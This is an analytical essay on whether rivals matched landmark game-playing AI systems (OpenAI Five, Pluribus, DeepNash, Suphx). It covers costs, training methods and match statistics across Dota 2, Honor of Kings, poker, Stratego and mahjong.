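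It is unclear whether anyone has seriously tried to match OpenAI Five in Dota 2. The best-documented later work is on other games. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still measures a newer system against OpenAI Five's 17 heroes, which suggests that no later Dota 2 program became widely known. The comparison is weak evidence about unpublished company projects and no evidence about hobbyist ones.

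### Tencent and Honor of Kings

Tencent came closest to matching OpenAI Five, using Honor of Kings, a mobile game it publishes in the same genre as Dota 2, the multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove what they saw as OpenAI Five's main limitation, its small pool of heroes. Their program could play 40 of the game's 101 heroes, with no restrictions on items.

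A larger pool of heroes makes training much harder because every combination plays differently. Going from 17 heroes to 40 raises the number of possible match-ups from 4.9 million to 214 billion. OpenAI chose heroes at random for each training game. Ye and colleagues tried this too, and it worked with 20 heroes. With 40, the program was still 400 Elo points short of the target level after 480 hours, a gap at which the weaker player wins about one game in eleven.

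They solved the problem by training in three stages:

1. They divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. In each group, a small network practised with the same two teams of five in every game, chosen so that each side won about half the time.
2. A larger network, the student, played the same match-ups and learned to copy the choices of the four smaller networks. Researchers call this distillation.
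3. The student continued training with random combinations from all 40 heroes.

The whole process took 336 hours, or 14 days.

The two laboratories disagree about how serious the original problem was. Ye and colleagues write that OpenAI had tried 25 heroes and found training unacceptably slow. But Berner and colleagues report that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and suggest that the same might be true of a full run. Their experiment covered only the early part of training, however, and they tested every program with the same five heroes. Tencent trained for longer and tested with the full pool, so its result is better evidence that random selection causes problems later in training. That result may also partly reflect Tencent's use of a smaller network and less computing power.

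Choosing heroes before a game also needed a new method. OpenAI had estimated the winning chances of all 4.9 million combinations in advance and then searched for the best choice at each turn. Tencent's program faced 214 billion combinations, too many for this approach to be practical, so it explored only the most promising sequences of choices. Teams chosen this way won 68% of 1,000 test games against teams made up of the available heroes with the highest individual win rates.

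From February to April 2020, the program played 42 matches against professional teams and won 40. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches. Over five days in May, it won 97.7% of 642,047 games in a public test open only to top-ranked players, who could play as often as they liked and earned rewards for beating it. This was a much harder test than OpenAI's, which was open to everyone.

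The program played at close to human speed, averaging 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top players, and reacting in 193 milliseconds. Like OpenAI Five, it received information directly from the game rather than from a screen.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun | Tencent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 17 of 117 | 17 of 117 | 40 of 101 |
| Network parameters | 159 million | 159 million | 17 million |
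| Training time | 180 days, spread over ten months | About 55 days | 14 days |
| GPUs | 980–2,976 | 1,024 | 320 |
| Ordinary processors | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 | 35,000 |
| Cost at assumed prices | $8–20 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |

The low figure for Tencent covers only a single successful run, and Tencent's cluster could support six or seven such runs at once. The company had also already invested heavily in the game. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an earlier Tencent program for one-against-one games, which used 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 GPUs.

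Honor of Kings is also an easier game. According to the 2025 review, it has a smaller map, fewer skills for each hero, fewer items to activate and shorter matches. Tencent therefore did not strictly match OpenAI Five, although it dominated professionals to a similar degree and with fewer restrictions.

The result is still good evidence that OpenAI held no secret that other teams needed. Tencent's program used a variant of PPO, a recurrent network and one set of weights for all heroes, much like OpenAI Five. Its matches against professionals began two months after OpenAI's full paper appeared in December 2019, so Tencent must have done much of the work before it could read the details. OpenAI had described its general approach earlier, and that was apparently enough for a well-funded team with its own experience in the genre.

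Tencent also had an advantage that AlphaStar's rivals lacked. The studio that develops Honor of Kings took part in the research, so the team didn't need another company's permission to read the game's internal data, use records of human matches or make its program available to the public.

### The challenge to League of Legends champions

In the most prominent recent proposal, Elon Musk suggested on 25 November 2025 that Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026 at a third game of this kind, League of Legends. *TLoL* (2025), a hobbyist's account of building AI for the game, quotes his two conditions. The model could see the monitor only through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and it could not react or click faster than a human.

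T1, the 2025 world champions, accepted the same week, but no one set a date. Sheep Esports reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, had replied "Let's Discuss".

These conditions are stricter than those the earlier systems played under. OpenAI Five and Tencent's program both received the state of the game as data, which a program limited to a camera could not do. According to GameRevolution, Musk also claimed that Grok 5 would be able to play any game just by reading the instructions, whereas OpenAI Five trained for months on a single game. A win would go well beyond what OpenAI showed in 2019, although in a different game.

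There is no known report in English or Korean that the match has been played or scheduled. Grok 5 is late. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave its expected release as the first quarter of 2026, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that it was still unreleased in early December. In November, Musk suggested that it might overtake a leading rival model within two or three months, which would probably mean 2027.

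T1 has meanwhile lost its title. The 2026 world final was between Gen.G and Bilibili Gaming (정, 2026, *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승*). T1 was scheduled to play three European human teams in an exhibition event on 5 December (정, 2026, *T1, 레드불 리그서 유럽 3팀 연달아 상대…레클레스는 Karmine Corp와 만날 수도*).

xAI has announced an aim, but there is no evidence that it has put people or computing power into League of Legends, so the challenge should not count as a failed attempt. We can infer almost nothing about how hard the game is from the delay of a general-purpose model.

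### The five questions applied to OpenAI Five

1. What did OpenAI achieve? It beat the world champions and nearly everyone else at a form of Dota 2 with 17 heroes and some items removed. A rival who took on all the heroes would be attempting something OpenAI never demonstrated.

2. Who tried, and how did it end? No serious attempt at Dota 2 itself is on record here, so there are no failures from which to estimate the chance of success. The seven-year gap could simply mean that almost nobody tried. Tencent's success in a related game makes it less likely that the task was beyond other laboratories.

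3. What does an attempt cost? About $2 million in computing for a team that already has working software and the right settings. A team that has to find them could spend several times as much, plus salaries. Large technology companies could easily afford either.

4. What did OpenAI publish, and what did it withhold? The paper lists the program's inputs, rewards, network design and main settings, and describes several mistakes. It does not supply the training code or the trained network. A rival would therefore have a good description of the method but a large engineering job ahead, and no way to test a new program against the original.

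5. What would a second success earn? Tencent could use its program inside its own product. It built a tool for testing whether heroes were too strong or too weak, offered weaker versions as opponents, and developed an AI to take over for players who lost their connection. Another company would get none of these benefits from Dota 2 unless it worked with Valve. OpenAI itself stopped training Rerun while it was still getting better, so even a stronger Dota player was apparently not worth much more to the laboratory that had built the first one.

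## Pluribus and what followed it in poker

Pluribus cost about $144 in computing to train, while AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each cost millions of dollars. No later program is known to have beaten professionals at six-player poker in a public test, and the price of computing cannot be the reason.

Pluribus grew out of Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm for two-player no-limit hold'em. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. According to Scientific American, Sandholm did not believe at the time that a program could do the same in a game with more players.

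### Why equilibrium carries no guarantee

Libratus was designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) use the Lemonade Stand Game to show how equilibrium play can fail with three players. Three sellers each choose a spot on the beach around a circular island, and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. If the spots are numbered like a clock face, 12, 4 and 8 form an equilibrium, but so do 1, 5 and 9. Suppose two sellers follow the first equilibrium and take 12 and 4, while the third follows the second and takes 5. All three have played an equilibrium strategy, but the sellers at 4 and 5 are next to each other.

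Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium in such games either, so Brown and Sandholm used methods that are not guaranteed to find one in six-player poker.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned through counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that other researchers introduced in 2007. The program plays a simulated hand against copies of itself, then goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned, since it can compute how all the copies would have responded.

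For each action *a*, the program keeps a running total called the regret, *R*(*a*). After each hand it updates the total:

*R*(*a*) ← *R*(*a*) + *v*(*a*) − *v*,

where *v*(*a*) is what the action would have earned and *v* is the average for the program's current mix of actions. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret:

P(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*),

where *R*⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses among them equally. This rule is called regret matching. The table follows one decision through two updates, with invented values in dollars.

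| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Value in the first hand (average −10) | 0 | +30 | −60 |
| Regret after the first hand | +10 | +40 | −50 |
| New probability | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Value in the second hand (average −16) | 0 | −20 | +60 |
| Regret after the second hand | +26 | +36 | +26 |
| New probability | 29.5% | 41% | 29.5% |

Raising looked terrible at first, so the program stopped raising. It started again because the other copies had changed their strategies too, perhaps by folding more often.

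In two-player games of this kind, the average of all the strategies the program has used approaches an equilibrium. With six players, there is only a weaker guarantee that, in the long run, the program's average result during training will be at least about as good as what the best fixed strategy would have achieved against the same opponents.

The first rounds of training are a problem because the program plays them at random, and their regrets stay in the total. After *T* rounds of ordinary CFR, the first round still has a weight of 1/*T*. Pluribus gave later rounds more weight during the early part of training, which lowers this to 2/(*T*(*T* + 1)). After 100 rounds, the first one counts for 0.02% instead of 1%. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimates that this made training about three times faster. Skipping very bad actions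 in 95% of rounds roughly doubled the speed again.

### Grouping hands and bets

No-limit hold'em has far too many situations for a program to store a regret for every action in each one. Pluribus therefore treats similar situations as identical, a technique called abstraction.

A player can normally bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, but a bet of $201 is hardly different from one of $200, so Pluribus considers only between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation. In the last two betting rounds, it considers only half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's money for the first raise.

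Pluribus also groups similar hands, since a ten-high straight plays much like a nine-high straight. By the last round there are about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations of private and shared cards, which Pluribus sorts into 200 groups averaging about 12 million each.

Training with these simplifications produced the blueprint, a strategy for the whole game. It is detailed enough for the first betting round but too coarse for the later ones, where Pluribus works out a better strategy during play.

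### Search during play

A chess program looks some moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a fixed value. This fails in games with hidden information. For example, a program might play rock-paper-scissors by choosing first and keeping its choice secret. If it assumes that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, all three of its own options look equally good, and it may settle on always playing rock. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

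Pluribus allows for such switches. At the point where its search stops, it assumes that every player still in the hand, including itself, can choose among four ways of playing the rest:

- the blueprint;
- the blueprint with the chance of folding multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the chance of calling multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the chance of raising multiplied by five.

Pluribus then scales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the fold-biased version folds 36% of the time, calls 43% and raises 21%. A one-sided plan does badly in this search because the simulated opponents switch to whichever version does best against it.

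Pluribus also has to keep its bets from revealing its cards. If it bet heavily only with its best hands, opponents would fold whenever it did. So before acting, it computes what it would do with every pair of cards that its opponents could think it has, then takes the action for the pair it actually holds.

Brown and Sandholm consider this limited search the most important improvement. They estimate that it reduced the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, which becomes impractical as players are added. Facebook AI (2019) claimed that the earlier techniques could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

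### What Pluribus cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at cloud prices of the time. That is 1.2 cents per core-hour, close to the one cent assumed earlier for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. During play, Pluribus ran on 28 cores and needed no GPUs.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Libratus used about 15 million core-hours. At Pluribus's price per core-hour, that would have cost about $174,000. Two years after Libratus, researchers used better methods to train Pluribus for a harder game at about 1/1,200 of that cost.

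The $144 leaves out labour and earlier versions of Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm used when choosing the raise sizes. Two people designed the program and Brown wrote the code, but most of it came from earlier work in Sandholm's laboratory, which had studied computer poker for more than 16 years. A rival starting from nothing would spend far more on programmers than on computing. Hiring two programmers for a year, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost $400,000, which many companies could afford.

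Some later papers give the impression that Pluribus was expensive. *PokerGPT* (2024) calls Pluribus's approach computationally expensive and memory-intensive, and *SpinGPT* (2025) says that computing Pluribus's strategy took substantial resources. That was true of Libratus but not of Pluribus. Researchers who thought Pluribus was expensive may have decided against trying to match it, even though they could easily have afforded to.

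### The matches against professionals

Poker researchers often measure results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The big blind, $100 in these matches, is a bet that one player must make before the cards are dealt. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), strong professionals win around 5 bb/100 against their usual opponents.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five opponents at a time, drawn from 13 professionals. Each professional had won at least $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. That would have been $4.80 a hand if each chip had been worth a dollar.

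A method called AIVAT adjusts that figure for luck. Suppose Pluribus chooses at random between betting and checking, with equal odds, and estimates that betting is worth $100 and checking $40, an average of $70. If it bets and wins $130, AIVAT subtracts the $30 by which betting beats the average and records $100. If it checks, AIVAT adds $30. The corrections cancel out in the long run even if the estimates are poor, so they do not favour Pluribus. AIVAT makes similar corrections for the cards, and together the two kinds of correction reduced the variance about ninefold.

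Without the adjustment, the standard error would have been about 7.5 bb/100, so even a program with a true win rate of 4.8 bb/100 would show a loss over 10,000 hands about one time in four. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper by the makers of a rival bot, point out that Pluribus lost money before the adjustment and call its result contentious. They also wrongly describe AIVAT as a score for how closely Pluribus followed a theoretically perfect strategy.

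The size of the remaining error is a better reason for caution. The 95% range for the win rate is about zero to 9.7 bb/100. Brown and Sandholm reported a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, which checks only for a profit; testing for a difference in either direction would give 0.056. The players also went 13 hands over the planned 10,000, and including those hands would have raised the win rate to 5.1 bb/100.

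In another experiment, single professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus:

| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | −4.0 | 2.2 |
| Chris Ferguson | −2.5 | 2.0 |
| Linus Loeliger | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Elias and Ferguson together lost 3.3 bb/100. If Pluribus were only as good as its opponents, the chance of both this result and the one from the main experiment would be roughly one in 500. Loeliger, whom many people considered the best in the world at this form of poker, according to Facebook AI, played later. His result is consistent with a small loss or a small profit. The results suggest that Pluribus was better than elite professionals on average, but Brown and Sandholm did not show that it was better than the best of them.

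Pluribus may also owe much of its success to hands that quickly came down to two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that only two players remain after the first betting round in a large share of hold'em hands, so it is unclear how well such programs would do if everyone stayed in.

### What the makers withheld

Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for training the blueprint and for deciding when to search, along with many of the settings. They described the search itself only in prose and did not list the raise sizes that Pluribus considers early in a hand. An expert could still rebuild most of the program from the paper, though probably not to exactly the same strength on the first try. Smithsonian Magazine therefore exaggerated when it reported that the algorithm would remain largely secret.

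Besides their concern for online poker, Pluribus's developers had a commercial reason to withhold the working code. Sandholm had founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which had exclusive licences to his laboratory's earlier code. That code made up most of Pluribus. He and Brown both had a financial interest in the companies.

Pluribus's code was withheld, so hobbyists had a lot of work to do to reproduce it. *Pluribus*, a project by Agnar22 on the code-sharing site GitHub, aims to implement the method, starting with a toy game called Kuhn poker and working up to full hold'em. Its description lists tasks but gives no playing results. In *Let's Read*, a forum discussion of the paper, the writer estimated that the hardware to run Pluribus would cost under $2,000 and would soon pay for itself online. One reader asked whether the pseudocode left out anything crucial and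 how much work it would take to rebuild the program.

### Later programs and commercial solvers

Much of the later research concerns two-player poker, where researchers can test their programs against Slumbot. Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, and its creator, Eric Jackson, later let anyone play against it online. The table combines scores collected in Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Hold'em Poker on Slumbot benchmark agent* with the one Provost and colleagues report for their own program.

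| Program | Win rate against Slumbot (bb/100) | Hands |
|---|---|---|
| GTO Wizard AI | 19.4 ± 4.1 | 150,000 |
| PokerGPT | 15.8 ± 4.9 | 10,000 |
| SpinGPT | 13.4 ± 12.9 | 30,000 |
| AlphaHoldem | 11.2 ± 1.6 | 100,000 |
| ReBeL | 4.5 ± 1.0 | Not given |

Brown's next poker project at Facebook was ReBeL, a more general method that combines CFR and search with neural networks. A different group built AlphaHoldem, which relies on reinforcement learning. These programs show that several teams could build strong two-player systems after 2019 without the code for Pluribus. They match the kind of result that Libratus achieved but match Pluribus only in part, because all of these scores come from two-player games.

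GTO Wizard AI is the system most likely to have matched Pluribus. A company that sells poker training owns it, and players use it as a solver, a program that works out near-optimal play for a given situation. It trained through self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and computes its strategy during the game. Provost and colleagues, who built it, say that it handles two-player games and many multiplayer formats. They report no six-player matches against professionals, so the company may have matched Pluribus years ago without demonstrating it.

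Such a demonstration is expensive. Provost and colleagues explain that top professionals expect to be paid what they could earn at high-stakes tables, and that a match must last weeks for skill to outweigh luck. Facebook paid the professionals in the main experiment $50,000, about 350 times the cost of training Pluribus. A company whose customers are already satisfied has little reason to pay for a match that might go badly.

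### Why a winning bot's owner stays silent

Someone who runs a bot anonymously on a poker site can test it against people and pay for the test with the money it wins from them. Suppose the bot wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands after the site's fees, with a big blind of $2, and plays 180 hands an hour across several tables. It would earn $18 an hour, or $144 in an eight-hour day, which is what Pluribus cost to train.

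That income depends on keeping the bot secret. Poker sites generally ban bots and can close their accounts, and opponents will avoid a table if they know they are likely to lose. Publishing the method would also help competitors. The owner would give up the income for a paper about a result that Brown and Sandholm had already published.

Paterson and Sanders are an exception. Their bot, Patrick, played 64,267 real-money hands on a poker site in January and February 2023, at the lowest stakes available, with a big blind of two cents. It ran on consumer hardware and read the screen like a human player. It looked for weaknesses in its opponents instead of approximating an equilibrium. Patrick won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the site's fees and 3.7 after fees and rebates, while the average player it faced lost 13.0.

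At those stakes, its profit came to about $48. Paterson and Sanders put their margin of error at about 2 bb/100. If luck affected Patrick's results as much as it affected Pluribus's unadjusted results, the 95% margin would be closer to 6 bb/100. The profit after fees could therefore be luck, though the result before fees probably was not. Patrick also faced much weaker opponents than Pluribus did, so it did not match Pluribus.

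The case does show that two people could run a bot on a real site for eight weeks without the withheld code. Its owners probably wrote a paper about it partly because it earned only $48. Owners of very profitable bots have much more to lose by publishing, so private successes are more likely to stay hidden in poker than in StarCraft II or Dota 2. The public silence since 2019 is therefore almost no evidence of whether many people have matched Pluribus privately or nobody has.

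### Language models at poker

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether general-purpose language models can play poker without special training. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI and used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck on the results. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) then gave three models rules written by human experts to use against the same opponent. The rules covered about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand, and software showed the model only those that applied to its current decision.

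| Model | Loss alone (bb/100) | Loss with PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 | Not tested |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost more than the roughly 65 bb/100 that a player loses by always folding when facing a bet. Three years later, the best models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had. Li and colleagues released their code, so others can check the result. However, the experts who wrote the system's rules had studied the output of solvers, so the system indirectly depends on the methods it is meant to do without.

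Some of the remaining mistakes are basic. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. Models also tend to play the same hand the same way every time. A good professional would exploit this habit, but GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so the scores may overstate how well the models play. The scores also come from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. According to GTO Wizard's undated *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model has yet won.

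Playing this way is expensive. The 5,000 hands cost $1,915 for GPT-5.4, about 13 times as much as the entire training of Pluribus.

Other tests are weaker evidence of the level of play. OpenAI's o3 won *PokerBattle.ai*, a tournament for nine language models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, as tbreak reported. According to SweetSoftPillow, in *AI Poker Tournament Results*, each model played 3,799 hands, and the top two finished only $3,050 apart. That difference, 4 bb/100, is well within the range of luck. Smaller samples are even less reliable. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), models played just 100 hands each against Slumbot, and a model with four billion parameters finished well ahead of GPT-5.

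Language models can also write poker programs. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had several models write bots that then competed in a six-player tournament, and Claude 4 Sonnet's bot won. The bots played only each other, so the result does not show how they would do against people. But if a coding model can rebuild Pluribus from the published pseudocode, the work that once protected it from rivals will also become easy.

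### The five questions applied to Pluribus

1. What did Brown and Sandholm achieve? Pluribus beat elite professionals on average at six-player no-limit hold'em, by a margin that is large in poker terms but uncertain. It roughly broke even with the strongest opponent it faced.

2. Who tried, and how did it end? There is no public record of a serious attempt followed by a six-player match against professionals, so there are no failures to count. GTO Wizard AI may be strong enough, and private bots may be too.

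3. What does an attempt cost? About $144 in computing for the final training run, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in salaries for a team without existing code, and at least $50,000 for a convincing test. Cost would stop a student but not a company.

4. What did the makers publish, and what did they withhold? They published the method in detail and kept the code. That probably slowed down hobbyists, but strong two-player programs appeared anyway, and there is no sign that experts lacked a necessary idea.

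5. What would a second success earn? Very little in public. Brown told Scientific American, "We're going to close the books on poker now", because six-player poker was the final milestone, and Fortune (2019) reported that neither he nor Facebook had any immediate plans to commercialise the technology. In private, a second success could earn a steady income, either from selling a solver, which requires no match against professionals, or from running a bot, which requires secrecy.

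## Stratego and mahjong, where rivals returned

Rivals did return to Stratego and mahjong. DeepMind announced in 2022 that it had mastered the board game Stratego, and three years later a small university team built a much stronger program for less than $8,000 in computing. In mahjong, a Microsoft program reached a top rank in 2019, and Tencent announced in 2023 that its own program had done the same.

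### What DeepNash achieved

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on their side of a board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and usually the lower-ranking one is captured. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Pluribus worked out what it would do with every possible hand, but Stratego has too many arrangements for a program to do the same.

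DeepMind's program, DeepNash, learned through self-play and did not search during games. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022) that Stratego "has now been mastered". DeepNash's main test against people was 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022, of which it won 42. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts DeepNash third in the site's ranking.

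Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that DeepNash's Gravon matches were a weak test. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it. It played at expert level but had not mastered the game. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, so they had an interest in this comparison, but the championship record supports them.

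### How Ataraxos works

The rival program, Ataraxos, uses one neural network to arrange its pieces and another to choose its moves. Both learn through self-play without human games. To keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, training penalizes Ataraxos for departing from random play. The penalty and the size of the learning steps both start large and shrink as training goes on. The program stayed weak when Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly. Reducing it too quickly made the program improve fast but become predictable and often easy to exploit.

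A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses these guesses to generate possible boards, tries its candidate moves on them, and plays each game on for up to 40 moves. The average result gives each move *a* a value, *Q*(*a*). If π(*a*) is the probability that the move network gives to the move, then, leaving out a second and weaker penalty,

new probability of *a* ∝ π(*a*)·exp(*Q*(*a*)/*c*),

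where *c* is 0.02. Suppose two moves start out equally likely and the search values one of them 0.02 higher. Its probability rises from 50% to 73%. This search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of games against the version without search. When the team removed the term that ties the search to the move network, the rating fell to 1,733. The search had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

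In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player. The games were spread over three weeks to give him time to prepare. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two had been equally strong, a result this one-sided in the 16 decisive games would happen about once in 4,000 series. Visitors to the 2025 World Championship then played 40 games against it and won two.

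The team also asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs. DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### New ideas or cheaper machines

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 GPUs for a week, then 4 GPUs for four days | |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 | At least 375–560 times |
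| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million | 34 times |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion | 100–200 times |

DeepNash's training time comes from the memory of one of its authors, so its cost is approximate.

Ataraxos needed 34 times fewer games than DeepNash because it used better learning methods, not faster hardware. That figure understates the improvement, since Ataraxos also ended up much stronger. The cost of each game fell by a further factor of 11 to 17. Part of that drop also came from a better method. Ataraxos trains only on moves that turned out much better or much worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The remaining factor of roughly 4 to 7 comes from newer chips, faster software and differences in network size. This split is rough because the team measured the 2.5 on its own program, not on DeepNash. Even so, better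 methods account for a factor of about 80, and machines and software for less than a tenth of that.

Fast software made the project feasible for a university group. The team wrote a version of Stratego that runs on graphics processors and aimed for about 10 million moves per second. At that speed, the 208 billion moves in the training run would take about six hours.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, had similar success with a simple real-time strategy game. They trained for seven days on four GPUs, using a simulator that produces over 40 million frames per second. Their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They too trained only on the most informative moves, which halved the computation in each round. Rivals to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can't easily train this fast, because they have to run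 the publisher's own game, which is much harder to rewrite.

### Mahjong and the Tenhou ranking

In Japanese mahjong, four players each hold 13 hidden tiles and take turns drawing and discarding until someone completes a winning hand. A game usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds, and the total score decides the final placing. Luck plays a large part, so measuring a player's strength takes thousands of games.

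Most programs have been tested on Tenhou, a Japanese website that ranks players in levels called dan. In the strongest room that admits programs, an 8-dan player gains 75 points for first place and 30 for second, and loses 150 for last. The loss for last place grows by 15 points with each dan, so every player has a level at which gains and losses balance. This is the player's stable rank. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₄ are the shares of games in which the player comes first, second and last,

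stable rank = (5*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/*p*₄ − 2.

Microsoft's program, Suphx, came first in 29.3% of its games, second in 27.5% and last in 18.7%, which gives a stable rank of about 8.8. The other common measure is record rank, the highest level a player has reached. It favours people and programs that play a lot, since they have more chances of a lucky run.

Microsoft's mahjong program Suphx reached 10 dan in 2019 after more than 5,000 games in four months, according to Asian Scientist's *Microsoft AI Masters Mahjong* (2019). Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) explain in *Suphx* that it first learned to imitate strong players and then improved through self-play. During self-play, they gave the program the other players' tiles at first and then gradually hid them. Its stable rank over 5,760 games was 8.74, compared with 7.46 for top human players in the same room. The strongest players mostly use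 another room, which does not admit programs.

Suphx was cheap to train. Each experimental version trained on 1.5 million games, using 44 GPUs for two days. The version that played on Tenhou trained on about 2.5 million games, which would have taken about 3,500 GPU-hours at the same rate. That would cost about $3,500 at the price assumed for the other systems, $1 per GPU-hour.

### The programs that came after Suphx

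| Program | Maker | Highest rank on Tenhou | Games played | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | Microsoft | 10 dan, 2019 | 5,760 | 8.74 |
| NAGA, as of March 2020 | Dwango | 8 dan | 9,649 | 6.64 |
| NAGA, later | Dwango | 10 dan, by about early 2023 | 26,598 | Not given |
| Goku | University of Tokyo students | 7 dan, 2022–23 | Not given | Not given |
| LuckyJ | Tencent | 10 dan, July 2023 | 1,321 | 10.68 |
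| Mortal | One developer | Not admitted | None | Unknown |

NAGA predates Suphx's success. Dwango Media Village's *Deep Learning Mahjong AI "NAGA"* (2019) describes a program that learned by imitating top players, joined Tenhou in October 2018 and reached 8 dan within three months. It was still at 8 dan when Li and colleagues published their paper in March 2020, and it reached 10 dan within the next three years.

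Tencent announced on 11 July 2023 that LuckyJ had reached 10 dan. LuckyJ needed 1,321 games to get there, compared with 5,373 for Suphx and 26,598 for NAGA, according to TechNode's *Tencent's mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023). LuckyJ's stable rank is nearly two dan above Suphx's. But if that rank is based on only those 1,321 games, its 95% margin of error is about two dan either way, compared with about 0.8 for Suphx. LuckyJ clearly matched Suphx and was probably better, though the gap may be small.

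Nobody knows how strong Mortal is. Its developer, known as Equim, published the code in April 2022. That August, in *Should I release the trained model of my mahjong AI?*, Equim decided to keep the trained network private because an online version already did what the program was meant to do. Equim explains in *FAQ* that Tenhou refused to give Mortal an account because an individual, not a company, had made it. AlphaStar's rivals had a similar problem with Blizzard's ranking. In contrast, the administrator of a Stratego website let Sokota and colleagues hold their match there.

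### A return that fell short

Goku is the clearest case of a team returning to one of these games without reaching the earlier level. Four University of Tokyo students built it in the 2022 fiscal year with 2.7 million yen (about $20,000) from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). They wanted to make an analysis tool for professionals, which required a program that played at or near professional strength. The students report in IPA's *麻雀プロのためのAI牌譜解析ツール* that Goku reached 7 dan in less than a year, a rank achieved by only the top 1.2% of Tenhou players. The project's supervisor praised this progress in IPA's *2022年度 未踏IT人材発掘・育成事業 採択案件評価書* but listed matching the strength of Suphx and NAGA among the remaining goals.

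Although Goku was a student project, it seems fair to count it as a serious attempt that failed. The grant was several times what Suphx's training would have cost at today's prices, and the students sped up their own training more than a hundredfold. They were short of time more than money, and a team that continued for another year might have succeeded.

### Comparing the returns with the model

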